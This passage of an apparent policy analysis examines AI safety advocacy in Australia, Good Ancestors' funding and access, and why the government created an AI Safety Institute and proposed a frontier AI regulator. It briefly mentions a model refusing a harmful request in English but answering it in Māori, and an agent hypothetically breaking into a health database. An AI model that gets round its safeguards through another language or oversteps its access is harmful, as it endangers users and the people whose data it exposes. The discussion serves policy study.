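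### Whether New Zealand could rely on Australia

New Zealand could reasonably rely on Australia for much of the testing. A model that can help an amateur make a pathogen is just as dangerous in Auckland as in Sydney, so there is little point in both countries running the same test. But New Zealand would need an agreement like those Australia has with the United Kingdom and Canada to see confidential results. The AISI's small budget would also limit how thoroughly it could test each model.

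Some risks also require local testing. A model might refuse a harmful request in English but answer it in Māori, and an Australian tester would have little reason to check for this.

Australia's proposed rules would only partly protect New Zealand. If OpenAI improved its supervision of experimental agents to satisfy the Australian regulator, New Zealand government agencies would benefit too, because the agents run on the same systems. But if an agent broke into a New Zealand health database, Australian law might not require the company to report the incident, and would give New Zealanders no right to compensation. The Australian bill could also change before it passes, and New Zealand has no vote on it.

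The two countries could instead share a regulator. Food Standards Australia New Zealand already develops many food standards for both, and ministers from both countries help approve them. The governments also tried to create a joint medicines regulator, but abandoned the plan in 2014 after years of negotiation. A joint AI regulator is unlikely soon because it would need laws in both parliaments and a New Zealand government willing to accept mandatory rules.

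A small New Zealand unit would be more realistic. If the country spent as much per resident as Australia spends on the AISI, the unit would have about A$1.4 million a year, enough for seven people at A$200,000 each. They could study foreign test results, test models in Māori and receive incident reports from developers. The slow handling of OpenAI's warning about the Medicare breach showed why receiving these reports matters.

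Such a unit need not conflict with the light-touch approach. National and ACT both want New Zealand to be a "fast follower" of good practice overseas, which is difficult without staff who understand what other countries have found. ACT's leader, David Seymour, wanted somebody in government to watch for such practice.

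## How a small community gains policy access

Australia's AI safety advocates have regular contact with ministers and their staff, while New Zealand's mostly do not. This access means the Australian advocates are heard, but it does not by itself show that they have influenced any decisions. Advocates can also be credited with changing a decision whether or not they did.

Access is the easiest to show, because emails, attendance lists and committee transcripts record it. Good Ancestors reports that its meetings with elected officials increased roughly tenfold over 12 months, and released emails confirm that it was in regular contact with Charlton's office. But access may not change policy. Hunter Jay, who directs the Sydney AI Safety Space, wrote a short submission to the 2024 Senate inquiry. Two years later, Jay complained in *A Response To The Australian Government's Response To The Senate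 AI Report* that the government had ignored the two most important categories of risk.

Influence is harder to show because it requires comparing what the government did with what it would otherwise have done. The best evidence would be a draft policy that changed after a meeting to include something only one group had requested. Good Ancestors says it persuaded the government to change a fund's rules to allow grants for reducing global catastrophic risks. Few other groups would have asked for that, so the claim would be quite convincing if the charity named the fund and published the correspondence.

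Being credited with policy wins is weak evidence of influence. According to the Astral Codex Ten Scene Wiki, when the blog Astral Codex Ten gave Sadler US$65,000 for policy work, it said that his colleague Nathan Ashby's team had won "significant victories", including on AI safety. But the blog had also funded Ashby, so it was judging its own earlier grant. Credit still matters to a small group, because donors are more likely to support people they believe have succeeded.

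### Money and staff

Good Ancestors started small. CivicGraph's *Good Ancestors Policy Ltd* (2026), which copies data from the charity register, lists six volunteers and the equivalent of one full-time employee for 2023. The charity received A$695,000 that year and spent A$146,000. Later grants allowed it to hire Luke Freeman, who had run the charity Giving What We Can, and Emily Grundy, who had researched AI governance at MIT.

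Its largest known donor is the American funder Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, which recommended two grants to Good Ancestors totalling US$582,000 over two years. Open Philanthropy also recommended US$2.32 million over two years for Global Shield, which campaigns on catastrophic risks and is focusing first on the United States and Australia. Sadler is on the board or an advisory board of Global Shield, so the two groups are not entirely separate.

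Smaller donors can matter when a group is struggling. One gave Good Ancestors US$5,000 through Manifund despite thinking the group was reasonably likely to close anyway. Good Ancestors blames its funding difficulties on Australian charity law and a shortage of large local donors. It says that without enough public donations, its senior staff would have to spend more time fundraising.

Good Ancestors does not want more than half its income to come from a single donor. If it spread the Open Philanthropy money evenly, at US$291,000 a year, it would need at least that much from other donors each year. The limit protects it from one donor's change of mind, but it could still meet the limit with money from just two American foundations. Other foreign funds may have different priorities. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) recommended US$336,000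 for an AI safety hub in Singapore, but its list does not include Good Ancestors or the Sydney hub. They may not have applied.

Dependence on foreign donors also affects which harms have paid advocates. Donors who want to prevent a global catastrophe have a reason to fund Good Ancestors but much less reason to fund Electronic Frontiers Australia's work on privacy. Yet when the Safe AI Campaign asked Australians about AI's biggest risk, more named privacy than loss of control. The UK AI Security Institute has also paid for Good Ancestors' research on new AI risks, so a foreign government body has funded a group that lobbies Australian ministers. Such funding should be disclosed, and Good Ancestors has disclosed it, but foreign involvement is not unusual in a debate where the main companies are also foreign.

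Australian money could change how the AI safety community gains policy access. The Minderoo Foundation Group received A$4.9 billion in the largest single donation ever recorded by the charity regulator, the ACNC. Only a small part of that is likely to go towards AI, but the foundation employs a head of existential threats and runs the Safe AI Campaign. Its report *Building trust in AI. Unlocking adoption* (2026) describes a roundtable the foundation held at Parliament House on 14 May 2026, attended by Ayres, Charlton and the Deputy Prime Minister, Richard Marles. The other guests included Edward Santow, senior industry department officials, and staff from KPMG and a data centre company. The attendance list includes no one from Good Ancestors or a union, so a rich newcomer may gain access without sharing it with existing groups.

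No public figure appears to exist for what industry bodies spend on AI policy in Australia, so budgets cannot be compared directly. Industry's advantage is easier to see in what it can offer, since a data centre company can promise investment, while a charity can usually offer only advice or a public endorsement.

### What helps in Canberra

Few people in Australia specialise in AI safety policy, so a small group has less competition for officials' attention. A donor on Manifund argued that it would take fewer people to change policy in Australia than in the United Kingdom or the United States, and that a successful law might spread to other countries. Plain tobacco packaging began in Australia, and more than 20 countries have since adopted it. This is a good argument for funding Australian advocacy, though most Australian laws do not spread this way.

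Specialists who can explain a narrow problem do well in open consultations. Good Ancestors' *AI Infrastructure Under the SOCI Act*, a submission on critical infrastructure law, describes hypothetical attacks that investigators trace to a Sydney data centre. The operator cannot easily tell which customer is responsible, and the government cannot order the operator to stop the attacks because the centre is not classed as critical infrastructure. An official can use an example like this without accepting any of the group's claims about human extinction.

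Former officials know how to make policy proposals practical. Sadler had been a public servant and a senior political adviser, and his group's plan for DNA screening did not require a new Act.

Crossbench senators (Greens, independents and members of small parties) offer another route to policy access because Labor lacks a Senate majority. They can start an inquiry, as Sarah Hanson-Young did in May 2026, if enough other senators vote with them. *From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026) explains that the larger joint committee that followed in August needed the approval of both houses. Hastie, Duniam and Violi (2026) described the committee as an Opposition initiative that the government had backed, in *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*. The committee's only independent member, according to GetUp's *Stop the Stitch Up* (2026), was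 Kate Chaney, who had signed the letter on DNA screening in May.

Allies help most when they have their own access to policymakers. Ayres is a former union official, so the unions' support for an AI safety institute probably carried some weight with him. Business support would have reassured ministers who feared discouraging investment. Good Ancestors has since begun working with churches, animal advocates and youth groups, but the broader a campaign becomes, the harder it is to tell whose support mattered.

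### What gets in the way

A change of minister can undo much of a small group's work. Campaigners had been making their case to Husic since 2023 and had to start again with Ayres and Charlton in 2025. A large company has the staff to build relationships with several ministers and their likely successors at once.

Technical staff are also scarce. Gradient Institute's *Impact Report 2025* reports involvement in 12 advisory boards and working groups, more than one for each of the ten people on its staff page. Meetings take staff away from the research that leads officials to invite them. The new AISI, which the advocates helped secure, recruits from the same small pool and may have made their own hiring harder.

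Companies have greater access partly because ministers seek them out. According to the GetUp petition, Marles said on 31 August 2026 that he would travel to the United States, partly to make Australia a second home for Anthropic. A minister is unlikely to make a similar trip to court a safety charity.

Companies can also choose which hearings to attend, while a small charity that wants to be heard can rarely turn down an invitation. Days after OpenAI disclosed the Medicare breach, The Straits Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic would not attend a Senate hearing on AI (*Anthropic, OpenAI will not attend Australian senate AI hearing on October 1*, 2026). But both companies sent representatives to Australia for the joint committee's hearings the following week, as did Google and Microsoft (The Queenslander, *AI giants fly in as safety, copyright debates heat up*, 2026).

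### The committee's letter and its hearings

The joint committee gave advocates a public hearing, but critics doubted its independence from both the government and the companies. Albanese's office marked up a copy of the committee's early advice before the committee sent it to him in October. The news agency AAP, which had seen the markings, said in a report carried by The Queenslander that a senior adviser had made several suggestions and written "fine" beside some passages. The independent senator David Pocock said this showed that the office had vetted the recommendations, and he feared that the committee's work was serving a political purpose.

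Jo Briskey, the committee's Labor chair, and Jonno Duniam, its Liberal co-chair, insisted that the committee was working independently. Briskey said members had reached consensus on the letter, although some disagreed with the overall approach. Pocock also said the chair had had no time to consider changes, so the adviser's suggestions may not have reached the final text. Comparing the marked copy with the letter would show whether they did.

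Darcie Newland, who works on gender-based violence at the Working with Women Alliance, complained about the hearings in The Point. She accused parliamentarians of letting AI companies advertise freely. She was more concerned that discussion of future catastrophes was drawing attention away from present harms, such as fake sexual images that abusers use to humiliate or control women. She said the committee didn't ask about these harms. She also pointed out that the government treated technology companies as untrustworthy when it discussed online safety, but welcomed them as partners when it discussed AI.

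Her charge of a sales pitch seems too strong for the committee's work as a whole. The letter asked for creators to be paid and for independent experts inside AI companies, neither of which a company would put in a sales pitch. Newland's narrower complaint is more persuasive. Counting the questions in the transcripts could test it, and would also give the best evidence so far on whether attention to catastrophic risk displaces attention to present harm in Australian politics.

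### Why the government created the AISI

Four explanations are plausible, and each should have left some trace.

| Possible cause | What the record should show if it mattered | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Advocacy | Ministers adopting advocates' arguments or distinctive ideas | Close contact and similar functions, but little that was distinctive |
| The Seoul promise | Action soon after May 2024, with ministers citing the promise | Ministers cited it, but 18 months later |
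| Change of minister | Work starting under Ayres, after inaction or opposition under Husic | Recent work under Ayres, but no clear sign that Husic was opposed |
| Substitute for guardrails | Two linked decisions, with ministers preferring an institute to rules | Announcements a week apart, and a minister making that argument |

The evidence that advocacy led to the institute is weaker than the contact between Good Ancestors and Charlton's office suggests. Good Ancestors' *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26* (2025) asked for A$8–50 million a year, and the government provided about A$7.5 million. The submission argued that an institute would help Australia export AI testing services and that public distrust was holding back the use of AI. Neither minister made those arguments at the press conference announcing the institute, which the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources recorded.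 Ayres even said that Australians were big adopters of AI despite their apprehension. The institute's planned functions resembled those Good Ancestors had proposed, but institutes overseas already performed similar ones.

Both ministers cited the promise made at the Seoul summit, which the submission also used as an argument. The promise helps explain why Australia chose an institute that could join an international network. It does not explain the timing, since Husic had proposed guardrails four months after the summit without creating an institute. Campaigners may have made the promise harder for the government to forget, in which case both the promise and the advocacy contributed to the decision.

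Ayres said officials had worked on the institute over "the last few months", when he was already minister. This fits the idea that the change of minister mattered. But the change would explain much less if the department had prepared a similar plan for Husic. A departmental briefing from before May 2025 could show whether it had.

The best explanation for the institute's timing is that ministers wanted something to offer in place of guardrails. Charlton told the press conference that any rules made that day would "unquestionably be out of date" within six or 12 months, while the institute could keep learning. A week later the government abandoned the guardrails, but it could have done so without creating an institute, so the other causes also matter. Advocacy probably helped by making the idea of an institute familiar and broadly popular before ministers needed an alternative.

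### Why the government proposed a frontier AI regulator

The Medicare breach is a much more likely cause of this decision than earlier advocacy. If advocacy had been enough, ministers would probably have been moving towards a regulator before they learned of the breach. But Charlton defended the lack of one in May 2026, and Albanese did not mention testing or incident reporting in his July speech. The government learned of the breach on 19 September and announced the regulator 52 days later. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* describes the plan as the government's response to the incident.

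In addition to the breach, a string of hacking incidents involving companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had increased unease worldwide, The Straits Times reported. New Zealand is a rough comparison, because its ministers heard the same foreign news but did not propose a regulator. This suggests that the attack on an Australian website made a difference, although New Zealand was also in the middle of an election, which may explain some of the contrast.

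Earlier advocacy may have had more effect on what the regulator would do. Good Ancestors had submitted *AI Transparency and Incident Reporting to Support Ministerial Directions Powers* (2026) to the Department of Home Affairs on 30 April, 50 days before the breach. The breach then gave ministers an obvious reason to require incident reporting, but much less reason to make companies publish their safety frameworks, which Good Ancestors had also wanted.

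However, the European Union and California already had rules on both subjects, so officials could have copied those. The more distinctive parts of Good Ancestors' proposal are a better test of its influence, and the government did not adopt one of them, a higher standard for open-weight models. This suggests that officials drew on ideas already common among AI safety specialists, which Good Ancestors had helped to make familiar in Canberra. A departmental briefing showing that officials used the group's submission to design one of the six duties would be stronger evidence of its influence.
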